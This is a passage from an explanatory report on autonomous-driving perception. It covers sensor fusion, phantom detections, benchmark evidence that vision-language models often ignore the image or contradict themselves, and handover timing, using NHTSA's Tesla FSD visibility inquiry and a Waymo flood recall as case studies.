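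Lidar measures occupied space more directly, but small objects are hard to detect at long range. Laser beams spaced 0.1° apart vertically are 17 cm apart at 100 metres and 7 cm apart at 40 metres. An obstacle 15 cm high might fall between two beams at 100 metres, while at least two should hit it at 40 metres. A car at 110 km/h needs about 78 metres to stop at 6 m/s², so it may have to begin braking when the lidar has only one row of points on the obstacle, or none.

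A class-free map also has the problem with plastic bags and smoke described earlier. It does not help with a phantom red light, because a traffic light occupies the same space whatever its colour.

### A committee that checks road signs

A detector can correctly recognise the shape of a pedestrian or road sign but mistake a picture or projection for the real object, because the image has the right outline and colours. In an experiment on a closed road, a Tesla Model X slowed from 18 to 14 mph for a projected image of a pedestrian.

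GhostBusters, a research system for checking road signs, uses four small neural networks to judge different aspects of a detected sign:

- The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself hidden, and judges whether a sign would normally be there.
- The surface network looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through the sign.
- The light network checks whether the brightness is normal for a real sign.
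- The depth network uses how parts of the image move between frames as the car drives, since near objects shift more than distant ones.

A fifth network combines their internal results and classifies the sign as real or fake. In a test on 5,108 images, the system detected 99.4% of the projected signs without rejecting any real ones. A single network trained for the same task detected 97.6%. Each check took about 1.2 milliseconds.

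The four networks disagreed on about 90% of the images, so a rule that rejected a sign after any disagreement would be useless. The fifth network has to learn which combinations of results matter.

The system rejected no real signs, which is encouraging but does not show that such errors are extremely rare. Even if all 5,108 images had shown different real signs, the method from the section on testing would give an upper limit on the error rate of about 0.06%, or one sign in 1,700. Some of the images showed projections, so the true limit is higher. The researchers collected their sign images while driving at night, and would need to test the system in daylight and on other objects before using it more widely.

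All four networks also use the same camera. If dirt covers the lens or the sun shines into it, they may fail together. They are more independent than four copies of one detector because their tasks differ, but less independent than a camera and a lidar.

### When lidar or radar can settle the doubt

Lidar gives its clearest evidence against a phantom object when a beam passes through the place where the camera reports one. Suppose the camera reports a pedestrian 28 metres ahead, but several beams aimed where the pedestrian's body should be return from a wall 35 metres away. Unless the beams went through gaps or glass, that space is empty. If the beams don't return at all, the evidence is weaker, because dark clothing may reflect too little light.

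The weather changes how much a missing return means. Suppose camera reports with a certain score are right half the time. In clear weather, the lidar returns points from 95% of real pedestrians at that distance and from 2% of empty places. If it returns none, the chance that the pedestrian is real is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.98) ≈ 5%

In heavy spray, the lidar might return points from only 60% of pedestrians, and from 30% of empty places because of the water. If it returns no points, the chance that a pedestrian is there is then 0.40/(0.40 + 0.70), or about 36%. Under the rule in the previous section, if one missed object is as bad as ten false alarms, the car should keep any object with more than a 9.1% chance of being real. It would drop the pedestrian in clear weather and keep the pedestrian in spray. If a missed pedestrian is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold is about 1%, and the car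 should keep the pedestrian in both cases.

Radar is more useful for checking a phantom lorry than a phantom pedestrian, since a lorry normally produces a much stronger echo. But a car's software won't necessarily use its radar to reject a camera detection. The Tesla that slowed for the projected pedestrian had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors. Its designers may have chosen to trust the camera alone in such cases, because ignoring the camera could mean hitting a real person.

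Combining two sensors involves a trade-off between missed pedestrians and phantom detections. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 2% of pedestrians and each report a phantom in one frame in 1,000, with independent errors. If the car brakes only when both detect something, phantoms fall to one frame in a million, but the car misses almost 4% of pedestrians. If it brakes when either detects something, it misses only 0.04%, but the phantom rate doubles to about one frame in 500.

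The second rule is less safe when the sensors' errors share causes. If one tenth of each sensor's misses have a common cause, such as spray, both sensors miss about 0.23% of pedestrians together, nearly six times the figure for independent errors. Both sensors can also make the same false detection, for example when a shop window reflects a pedestrian to both the camera and the lidar. When the camera mistakes a person on a billboard for a pedestrian, the lidar correctly detects a solid surface there, so a check only for whether something is present would confirm the false pedestrian. The check should also compare shape, height and position, to distinguish a pedestrian from a flat panel three metres above the pavement.

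Lidar provides an independent check on a camera model only if its data is processed outside that model's network. When Mohan and colleagues added lidar to a camera model, its score for unknown objects rose only from 31.9 to 34.1. This was an exploratory test of one design, but the small gain is unsurprising because a combined network can still learn to ignore objects outside its training classes. A separate lidar channel can detect a solid object without the network having to recognise it.

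When the sensors conflict, no fixed ranking of them will always work. The Cruise car that hit a bus should have relied on its lidar, but in heavy spray the lidar may detect an object that isn't there. The car should therefore weight each sensor by the conditions and the type of object, and consider how much time it has to react. At 100 metres it can slow gently and collect more measurements, but at 30 metres a cluster of solid lidar points in the lane is enough reason to brake, even if the camera detects nothing.

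## Checking vision-language models that describe or plan the drive

Lidar can contradict a camera detector because both give a position. A vision-language model may output only "there is a pedestrian", with no position to check, and that sentence may depend little on the image.

### Answers that come from the question

A VLM generates its answer piece by piece, choosing words that are probable given the image and the text so far. If most questions about vehicles in its training data had the answer "going ahead", that answer is probable before the image has any effect. Researchers call this a language prior. If 79 of 100 vehicles are going ahead and 21 are turning, a model that always answers "going ahead" scores 79%, but it is wrong about every turning vehicle, including any that is about to cross the car's path.

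The effect of a false answer depends on how the text is used. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, separates language used in training, in planning during the drive and in explanations afterwards. A false caption in the training data may cause a planner to learn bad behavior, but it does not directly control the car during a trip. Text used during the drive can change the car's path immediately. *Vision and Language* (2026) treats language as a hazard signal and as a constraint on the planner, so a false "pedestrian ahead" could make the car slow down. A false explanation reaches only the driver or an engineer, but it may persuade them that a bad decision was good.

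### What DriveBench found

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, a test with 19,200 images and 20,498 questions. It has 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of image damage such as fog, water on the lens and transmission errors, and no image, for which the team gave the models a completely black picture.

Two of the 12 models, DriveLM and Dolphins, were trained for driving. The others were GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2, Phi-3, Phi-3.5, Oryx, and two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. Another language model, GPT-3.5, graded their answers against a detailed marking scheme. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100. Prediction questions are about what other road users will do, planning questions are about what the car should do, and behaviour questions are about the car's own future speed and steering.

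| Model and task | Clean images | Damaged images | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
| DriveLM, planning | 68.7 | 67.6 | 65.2 |
| DriveLM, prediction | 44.3 | 39.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B, planning | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B, prediction | 49.4 | 43.5 | 5.6 |

GPT-4o kept 97% of its planning score when it was given no image. Advice such as "slow down and keep a safe distance" suits most roads, so a grader can easily give it good marks. The prediction scores of DriveLM and Qwen2-VL fell sharply without images, so those answers did depend on them.

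The multiple-choice questions about how an object is moving avoid the grading problem. They have three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% without images, while Qwen2-VL 72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. A large fall is the better result because a model should decline to answer without an image. People scored 93.3% with clean images and considerably lower with damaged ones.

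Equal averages do not prove that a model ignored the image, since it could have got different questions right each time. LLaVA-1.5's individual answers are clearer evidence, because it answered "Going Ahead" whatever the image contained. The questions also contained clues. One asks about the object at pixel position (480, 520) in the front camera. An object near the middle of that image is probably a vehicle in the car's own lane, so "Going Ahead" is a good guess even without seeing the image.

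### Why ordinary scores hid the failure

DriveBench takes its questions from an earlier dataset, also called DriveLM. "Going Ahead" was the right answer to 78.6% of that dataset's multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour, so Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers. They also removed confusing cases, such as those where only the indicator light showed that a car was turning. They report in their preprint that they favoured images GPT-4o could interpret, which may have raised that model's scores on clean images.

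Many studies grade free text by its word overlap with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "the car ahead is stopped so slow down". The answer "the car ahead is moving so slow down" matches seven of the eight words in order but is wrong about whether the car has stopped. "Brake, the vehicle in front has halted" is correct but shares only "the". DriveLM had the best score on one such measure, ROUGE-L, but GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL 72B scored higher when GPT-3.5 graded the same answers. Xie and colleagues conclude that training on driving data had mainly taught DriveLM the expected sentence pattern.

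A language model used as a grader also gave different scores depending on the instructions and background information it received. A safety test is better if each question has one checkable answer, each possible answer is correct about equally often, and accuracy is reported separately for each correct answer.

The models could often recognise a bad image but did not mention it unless asked. When asked directly, Qwen2-VL 7B identified the type of weather damage to an image 76.7% of the time. When a question about a moving object mentioned the damage, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points on average, partly because it began to answer that it could not tell. The car's software could therefore ask the model about image quality first and ignore its description if the image is too poor. This check would be weak by itself, since GPT-4o identified the damage only 40% of the time across all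 types.

### Changing the picture or the wording

The black-image test is easy to repeat on a newer model. A stricter version swaps in a picture of another road and counts how many answers change when they should. A model that gives the same answer for an empty crossing and a crowded one isn't using the relevant part of the image.

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) ran tests of this kind on six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Moondream, SmolVLM, PaliGemma, LLaVA-OV, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL. They used 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They also added fog, rain or snow to some clear scenes without changing the road layout, so any change in the answer should come from the weather.

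The models changed their answers too little when the weather changed, and still gave confident driving decisions without an image. Their answers were consistent when a question was paraphrased, but consistency was close to chance when the question was negated. For example, a model might answer "yes" both to "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" and to "Should the driver leave the headlights off?" A car's software can check both forms and discard contradictory answers. Consistent answers to two paraphrases are much weaker evidence, because the same language prior can produce both.

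PaliGemma and SmolVLM both answered 66.7% of the bad-weather questions correctly. PaliGemma's accuracy was about the same whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no". SmolVLM was right on 85.8% of the questions where the correct answer was "no", but only 43.8% of those where it was "yes". If "yes" means there is a hazard, SmolVLM would miss more than half of the hazards.

Another useful test is to mirror the image, which should leave the distance to the vehicle ahead unchanged but turn "move left" into "move right". *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) applied this test to newer models in a simple motorway simulator. Where the check applied, Qwen3-VL-8B swapped left and right correctly in 11.9% of cases, Qwen3.5-9B in 9.7% and Gemma 4-12B in none. Their estimates of the gap to the vehicle ahead were wrong by 13 to 16 metres on average. The pictures contained the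 necessary information, because a control program that measured them directly was wrong by only 9 centimetres and passed every mirror check.

Every answer from the three models had the correct format, and two of the models crashed in only one of 12 simulated drives, compared with two crashes for the control program. Neither a valid format nor a low crash count over 12 drives is good evidence that a model used the image correctly. The distance errors may be smaller on real roads, however, because the simulator's simple drawings are unlike camera images.

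### Shuffled options and questions about the future

In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep the same answer when the options are reordered. They wrote roughly 2,700 four-option questions and counted an answer as reliable only if the model chose correctly in every round. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.2% in a single round to 66.1% under this standard. Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell from 79.1% to 69.1%, and CogVLM from 53.1% to 29.3%.

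The paper gives two conflicting explanations. In one place it attributes the drop to sensitivity to the order of the options rather than uniform guessing, and in another it attributes most of the drop to guessing. A simple model helps to separate them. Suppose a VLM knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest:

accuracy in one round = k + (1 − k)/4

accuracy in four rounds out of four = k + (1 − k)/256

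For GPT-4o, the first equation gives k = 68.3%, and the second predicts 68.4%, so guessing would explain about 8 of the 10 points it lost. For CogVLM, the second equation predicts 37.7%, so guessing would explain about 15 of the 24 points it lost. Guessing probably accounts for most of the drop, but the order of the options also seems to matter, especially for the weaker model.

Chang and colleagues also gave the models five seconds of video and asked about the scene up to 12 seconds later. GPT-4o's accuracy was about 59.1% at one second, 41.1% at four seconds and 31.6% at 12 seconds. LLaVA-Video started lower, at 53.7%, but was at 43.4% at 12 seconds, so the model that described the present better did not necessarily predict better.

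Some of this decline is unavoidable, because nobody can know from five seconds of video whether a car will turn into a side street 12 seconds later. The results at one and four seconds matter more for braking. The team retrained one model to predict its own descriptions of later frames from earlier frames alone. This raised accuracy from 48.2% to 50.7% at four seconds and from 38.1% to 43.6% at 12 seconds. However, the method predicts the future step by step, so it takes longer to answer.

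### From perception to decision

A model can describe a scene correctly and still choose a bad action. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with 6,650 questions that progress from objects to the whole scene to a decision. Two experienced drivers labelled each question, and a third person settled disagreements. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and versions of Gemma, Llama, LLaVA, Phi and Qwen.

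| Task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Find the object that matters most | 67.5% | 62.9% |
| Identify the state of a given object | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Recognise weather and light | 92.5% | 76.7% |
| Recognise special factors such as roadworks or an accident | 46.4% | 25.6% |
| Choose the best action | 57.0% | 49.5% |
| Judge whether a given action is safe | 51.9% | 55.1% |

GPT-4.1 had the highest average score, 64.8%. Most correlations between scores on different tasks were between −0.2 and 0.2, so a good score for recognising objects is poor evidence that a model will make good decisions.

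The benchmark also contains 60 pairs of very similar scenes. If the right action is "stop" in one scene of each pair and "continue" in the other, a model that always answers "stop" gets half of the single questions right but no complete pairs. A model with the same accuracy whose answers were independent would get 25% of the pairs right. Almost all the models got fewer pairs right than expected from their single-scene accuracy, which suggests that they relied on features common to both scenes.

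The commercial models in these studies are well over a year old, and the newer open models are small. A larger or more specialised model could do considerably better, so a carmaker should repeat the tests on the exact version it plans to install.

### Whether the stated reason reflects the action

Some driving models write a reason for the action they choose, such as "slowing for the cyclist". *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, warns that this text is generated and is not a faithful record of what caused the decision. A model can give a convincing reason for a wrong action. It can also reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning, as Tang and colleagues found in some cases. The most common flaws in the two Qwen models they analysed were logic errors, followed by missed visual clues and hallucinations.

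An engineer can test a model's stated reason for an action by changing the thing it refers to. Suppose the model slows the car and gives a cyclist as the reason. The engineer removes the cyclist from the recording, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the model again. If the model still slows the car by the same amount, the cyclist was not necessary for the action. If it no longer slows the car, the reason has passed one test. As with the inserted objects in the previous section, the edit has to look realistic.

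Checking the model's stated reasons at scale is also difficult. Tang and colleagues trained a model to label flaws in them automatically, and its labels exactly matched the reference labels in 65% of cases. That is useful for finding patterns in thousands of logs but too unreliable for judging a single crash. If the explanation comes after the action, it cannot have caused the action, and an incident report should treat it as a hypothesis to compare with the sensor data.

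### Asking a model to check itself

BetterCheck, the method that Mahawatta Dona and colleagues tested, has a VLM describe the same image three times. The software splits each description into sentences, asks the same model whether each sentence agrees with the other two descriptions, and can delete those that don't. The idea is that a real car should appear in all three descriptions, while an invented fire hydrant may appear in only one.

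People judged 85.6% of LLaVA's sentences correct. The check accepted 89% of the correct sentences but also 75% of the wrong ones. At those rates, for every 1,000 sentences, it would remove 36 of the 144 wrong ones and 96 of the 856 correct ones, reducing the share of wrong sentences only from 14.4% to 12.4%.

For GPT-4o, 99.6% of the sentences were correct before the check. Of every 1,000 sentences, the check would remove about two of the four wrong ones, along with 85 correct ones. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o made so few errors, but deleting dozens of true sentences for each false one could easily make a description less safe. The paper is more positive, concluding that the models can improve their descriptions this way.

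Deleting sentences also cannot add a pedestrian that the description left out. Measured against the dataset's labels for road users and signs, recall was 78% for GPT-4o, 56% for LLaVA and 26% for MiniCPM-V. If only one of three descriptions mentions a child between parked cars, the check may delete that sentence, even though it is the most important one.

Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, asked models to list the road users in 1,000 daytime images from Boston. The errors include wrong counts, such as listing two cars where there are three.

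| Model | Lists with no error | Surplus objects | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 1,418 | 2,862 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 28.7% | 252 | 1,591 |

All three models missed more objects than they invented. The team then used GPT-4o to compare LLaVA's first list with four more lists for the same image. This time the check rejected nearly everything, accepting only 57 of the 690 lists that the study counted as correct and 5 of the 310 it counted as wrong. The study must have used a looser standard of correctness here, because far fewer than 690 of LLaVA's lists had no error. With correct and wrong lists weighted equally, the check was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

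The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because in both cases the check measured how easily two texts can match, which is only loosely related to whether they are true. A short sentence such as "there are cars" is consistent with almost any description of a street, while two lists with exact counts rarely agree.

### When every caption contains the same pedestrian

Using several different models should help, since they may not all invent the same object. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, compare captions without asking another model to judge them. A language network converts each caption into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the lists form the rows of a matrix M. The method then splits the matrix into two parts:

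M = R + E

R contains the main patterns that the captions have in common, using as few patterns as possible to account for 95% of the variation in M. E contains what is left over. The score of caption i is the length of its row in E,

h(i) = √[E(i,1)² + E(i,2)² + …]

and the method selects the caption with the lowest score.

The team tested the low-rank method on 300 images from nuScenes, with captions from small versions of DeepSeek-VL2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. The selected caption was free of hallucinations in 87% of cases, compared with 71% to 80% for single models. When the models instead revised their captions using each other's, the rate was 79% to 82%. The low-rank method gained only 1 to 7 points when all the captions came from one model, so most of the benefit came from combining different models. The team had shrunk the images and increased the randomness of the captions to provoke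 errors, so the percentages don't describe normal use.

The method fails if the models make the same mistake, as Long and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a crossing is empty, but a poster behind it shows a person. Three models each write, "Cars are parked along the street. A pedestrian is on the crossing." If we simplify each caption to two numbers, one for the cars and one for the pedestrian, all three become (2, 1). A single pattern reproduces them perfectly, so E is zero and every caption gets the best possible score. A majority vote and a BetterCheck-style comparison would also accept the pedestrian.

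Suppose a fourth model correctly mentions only the cars, giving (2, 0). One pattern still accounts for 96.6% of the variation, which is enough for the method. The leftover is 0.20 for each of the three false captions and 0.73 for the true one, so the method ranks the only correct caption last.

The same calculation applies if the pedestrian is real and only one model mentions them. A method that favours agreement tends to favour ordinary descriptions, and the 87% figure would not show this because it measures false statements, not omissions.

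A conventional detector with lidar is a better check. As with the billboard in the previous section, comparing positions would expose the error, because the lidar would detect nothing on the crossing. The VLM has to give a position for each road user, and the software has to compare measurements from the same moment. The allowed position error also has to be small. If it were 13 metres, a real pedestrian 40 metres away would appear to confirm a false one that the VLM placed at 28 metres.

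The response should depend on which system reported the object. If only the detector reports a pedestrian, the planner should keep the entry, because VLMs miss many objects. If only the VLM reports a pedestrian in clear view at close range, the report is probably false. If the VLM reports something the detector has no class for, such as a sofa, the software should look for solid points at that position and not treat the missing detection as evidence against the object.

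### How long the checks take

Long and colleagues' method took 0.84 seconds per scene, compared with 1.7 to 2.6 seconds when the models revised their captions. They describe it as practical for real-time driving, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 metres in 0.84 seconds. In the earlier pedestrian example, this check alone would leave almost no time for anything else before full braking.

BetterCheck needs more steps, because checking each sentence of three eight-sentence descriptions against the other two descriptions takes 48 separate questions. In the 2026 study by Mahawatta Dona and colleagues, a single response took about six seconds on average. In that time, a car at 50 km/h covers 83 metres, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves more than 8 metres and may already have crossed the road.

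Faster computers and smaller models will shorten these times. Until then, a VLM suits decisions that can wait, such as choosing another route when the road ahead is closed. Each description should include the timestamp of its image, and the planner should discard the description once the scene could have changed too much.

### The case for VLMs in rare scenes

The main argument for using a VLM despite these errors is that it can name rare things, such as the burning car in the first section. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues contrast this with YOLO's fixed list of classes. The models they tested mentioned construction work, traffic cones and power lines without being given a list of permitted words. This is good evidence of a larger vocabulary, but the study did not run YOLO on the same rare scenes, so it doesn't show how often a VLM would be right where YOLO fails.

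Drive-P2D includes about 1,600 questions on high-risk scenes, which are scarce in training data. Average scores were higher on these than on all scenes, and the leading models improved mostly on decisions. This is encouraging, but a habit of giving cautious answers would also raise the score, because "slow down" is probably the right answer more often in a dangerous scene. Models still had difficulty recognising special factors such as roadworks, the task closest to what a VLM is supposed to add.

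*VLG-Drive* (2026) measured the effect on driving more directly by adding VLM features to a planner that already had information about the scene's geometry. In the harder stage of the test, which starts with the car displaced from its original state, the overall score rose by 2.25 points. The score for staying in the drivable area rose by 3.18 points, but the score for avoiding at-fault collisions changed by only 0.01 points. The VLM seems to have helped the car recover its path, while collision avoidance already depended mostly on the geometric information.

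A VLM can also help the detector instead of replacing it. Xie and colleagues used InternVL2 to identify how an image was damaged and choose a program to clean it up. On damaged images, this raised the score of BEVFormer, a camera detector, from 30.6 to 35.4 out of 100, compared with 51.7 on clean images. A wrong choice might make the image worse, but the VLM cannot directly add a pedestrian to the object list.

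These results support letting the VLM suggest extra caution but not letting it remove an object that another sensor has detected. Even extra caution has drawbacks, because GPT-4o listed 154 surplus objects in the 1,000 Boston images, or about nine a minute at one image per second. The car should therefore treat these reports like the unconfirmed OoD flags discussed earlier and not brake hard for them alone.

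### Questions from inside the car

Drivers may ask a cabin assistant questions that no image of the road can answer, such as whether the car's emergency braking works while it is towing a trailer. A false "yes" could lead the driver to rely on a feature that is switched off. DriveBench and Drive-P2D test road scenes, so their scores do not indicate how often an assistant would get such questions wrong. The carmaker can instead check the assistant's answers against the manual for each model, equipment level and software version, and have the assistant display the relevant passage with its answer.

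## Restricting operation and handing over control

When a check raises an alarm, or a car reaches a limit of its designed scope, the car has to drive differently, hand over control or stop. The table lists the responses from mildest to strongest, though the strongest isn't always the safest. Each relies on an assumption that may no longer be true outside the scope.

| Response | What it assumes | How it can fail |
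|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Lower speed reduces the danger | The place itself is dangerous, such as deep water, or following traffic is too close |
| Widen the gap to the vehicle ahead | The car still detects that vehicle | Spray or glare hides the vehicle, or another driver moves into the gap |
| Alert the driver | The driver is attentive, can see the road and has time to act | The alert comes too late, or the driver has learned to ignore it |
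| Ask remote staff | The car can wait, the connection works and somebody is free | Many cars ask at once |
| Stop | The car can reach a safe place, or other drivers will notice it in time | The car blocks a fast lane or a junction |
| Bar a type of road or weather for the whole fleet | The company can tell in advance where and when the danger is likely | The danger appears somewhere else |

Slowing down helps with most dangers because braking distance increases with the square of speed. Braking firmly at 6 m/s², a car needs 75 metres to stop from 30 m/s (108 km/h) but only 33 metres from 20 m/s. A wider gap gives the car more time if the vehicle ahead brakes. If spray delays detection of that braking by one second, a car at 20 m/s needs another 20 metres. But the software that keeps the gap relies on the detector's object list, so if the detector loses the vehicle ahead, the car may accelerate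 towards it.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice, such as permission to drive round a parked lorry, while the car keeps driving itself. A car at 30 m/s travels 300 metres if an answer takes 10 seconds. Remote staff can therefore help a car that is waiting or moving slowly, but they can't tell it to brake for a pedestrian in time. They also rely largely on the car's own cameras, so glare that hides an object from the model may hide it from them too.

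A fleet-wide ban is the only response in the table that doesn't depend on the car detecting the danger. It is also the least selective, because it keeps cars off many roads that would have been safe.

The car doesn't have to try these responses in order. It should slow down in thin fog, for example, but stop immediately for deep water. Engineers should therefore specify how the car responds to each condition and when it must switch to a stronger response.

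### A time budget for poor visibility

Suppose a supervised car is travelling at 30 m/s and a stationary vehicle blocks its lane. The system takes 0.5 seconds to detect the problem and alert the driver, the driver takes 3 seconds to respond, and the car then brakes at 6 m/s². All these values are assumptions. The distance needed is

v × (0.5 + 3) + v²/(2 × 6) = 105 + 75 = 180 metres

If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, the car reaches the other vehicle before the driver has even started to brake, and hits it at full speed. Setting the distance to 100 metres gives the highest speed at which the car can still stop:

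v² + 42v − 1200 = 0, so v ≈ 19.5 m/s, or 70 km/h

The result depends heavily on who brakes and when.

| Assumptions | Distance needed from 30 m/s | Highest speed with 100 m of visibility |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 180 m | 70 km/h |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 218 m | 63 km/h |
| Driver takes 10 seconds to respond | 390 m | 32 km/h |
| Car slows at 2 m/s² while it waits for the driver | 144 m | 85 km/h |
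| Car brakes at 6 m/s² without waiting | 90 m | 114 km/h |

The vehicle travels half of the original 180 metres in the three seconds the driver takes to respond. Even gentle braking during that time saves 36 metres, so a system that only sounds an alert and keeps its speed wastes much of the available distance. A 10-second handover, like the one in the earlier Level 3 example, suits a planned motorway exit but not an obstacle in fog.

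The last row assumes that the car detects the obstacle as soon as it comes within 100 metres. If fog also weakens the detector, so that it recognises the obstacle only at 50 metres, the highest speed falls from 114 to 78 km/h. The speed limit should therefore depend on how far away the car can reliably detect obstacles, which may be much less than how far a person can see.

The car also has to slow down before it reaches the fog. Slowing from 30 to 19.5 m/s at 2 m/s² takes about 5 seconds and 130 metres. If it recognises the fog only once inside, it travels those 130 metres too fast to stop for anything it meets. The fog itself should trigger the response, because waiting for an obstacle to appear uses up the time the driver needs.

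### Tesla's late alerts

The US regulator's inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility shows the same problem on real roads. When Tesla began its switch to cameras alone, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras no longer provide a good enough view of the road and to warn the driver.

NHTSA opened the inquiry, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four crashes. It covered an estimated 2.41 million cars and is separate from the phantom braking inquiry described earlier. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert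 until immediately before the crash.

Under the assumptions above, a driver at 30 m/s needs 165 metres to respond to an alert and stop. The alert must therefore come at least 5.5 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. An alert one second before impact leaves the driver no time to brake.

Tesla's responses also revealed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FSD missed objects in these crashes rather than hallucinating them, but the degradation monitor should guard against this kind of error. The monitor also has to work when the object list is empty, since an empty list could mean either a clear road or a blinded camera.

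Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but would not necessarily have prevented them. It probably would not have changed the other six. This is fairly strong evidence that the update alone is not enough, although nine crashes are too few to estimate how much it helps in general.

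NHTSA also believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently. Without data on the miles driven in fog or glare, the count can't show whether FSD crashes more often than human drivers in the same conditions.

Tesla has been much more confident in public, saying in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Using the sensor's measurements more directly could plausibly help with glare, because ordinary image processing can lose detail in very bright areas. It would help much less with thick fog or dust, which scatter and block light before it reaches the camera. The regulator did not know when Tesla had introduced the capability or which cars had it.

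NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, also lists public statements for Tesla to justify. In one, Elon Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and in another, the company said FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. Tesla's website states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But a driver who believes the broader claims has less reason to take over before an alert, so the timing of the alert matters more.

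The deadline for Tesla's reply was 12 August 2026. No public reply or decision on a recall seems to have appeared by early December.

### What to ask about any visibility monitor

The July request contains 24 questions, many of which would suit any system that has to recognise when it can't perceive the road. The agency excludes conditions the car can clear by itself, for example with wipers or headlights, so the monitor matters when those have not restored the view. The most useful questions can be condensed into eight:

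1. **Which conditions can the monitor not recognise?** Tesla must list these separately from the conditions in which FSD stays on and those in which it hands over. They are the most dangerous, because the driver will get no alert.
2. **How far away can the sensors detect and classify an object?** The answer should include separate distances for clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Engineers can put these straight into the time budget.
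3. **How long does each step take?** The request divides the process into recognising the condition, deciding what to do, alerting the driver and switching off. As with OoD detectors, the worst case matters as well as the average.
4. **What does the car do while it hands over?** Braking, steering and simply letting go leave the driver with very different situations.
5. **What does the driver see, hear or feel?** The maker should also say whether the driver can dismiss the alert, and provide evidence that people notice it.
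6. **How often is the monitor right?** Tesla must give the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed conditions and correct decisions to stay silent, and say how many training and test examples show fog, glare or dust.
7. **What happened when the maker reduced false alarms?** A change that prevents unnecessary braking may also cause the monitor to miss more real hazards.
8. **What do drivers believe the system can do?** The request asks about advertising, drivers' understanding of the limits and their reaction times.

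The fifth question concerns a 2024 design change, in which Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter alert may be reasonable if drivers have learned to ignore a loud one because of frequent false alarms. But if it adds one second to the driver's response time, the highest speed in the 100-metre example falls from 70 to 61 km/h. The maker should therefore measure response times before and after such a change.

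The agency also asks for the background to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Radar can detect many vehicles through fog that hides them from a camera. Radar could therefore give the monitor independent evidence that the camera is missing something, although it also produces the ghost objects described earlier.

### A flood the car recognised

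In the Tesla crashes, the system often failed to detect in time that it had reached its limits. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car did detect floodwater that it might be unable to cross, but it slowed down and drove on.

The car's perception was correct, but its response was too weak. Slowing down is sensible for a shallow puddle, but deep water can make even a slow car lose control. At 40 mph, a car braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 40 metres to stop. It is unclear whether this car had that much room, but even if it did, it would have stopped only if its software had treated possible deep water as a reason to stop.

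The recall describes the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads. Waymo may have made its cars less likely to stop there because of the traffic behind them. That would be reasonable for an uncertain detection of a plastic bag, but not for water the car might be unable to cross.

Waymo's first remedy restricted where and when the cars could operate. On the day of the incident, it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps to avoid fast roads with a higher risk of flooding. All 3,791 driving systems covered by the recall received this interim remedy that day. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and required an amended report describing it.

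A weather limit works even if the car can't judge how deep floodwater is, and a company can introduce one within hours. But rain upstream can flood a road where the sky is clear, and a burst water main can flood one in any weather. Stricter limits would cover more of these cases but would also keep cars off many dry roads. So the car still needs its own rule for floodwater, such as stopping before any flooded stretch whose depth it can't determine.

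### Closed lanes on freeways

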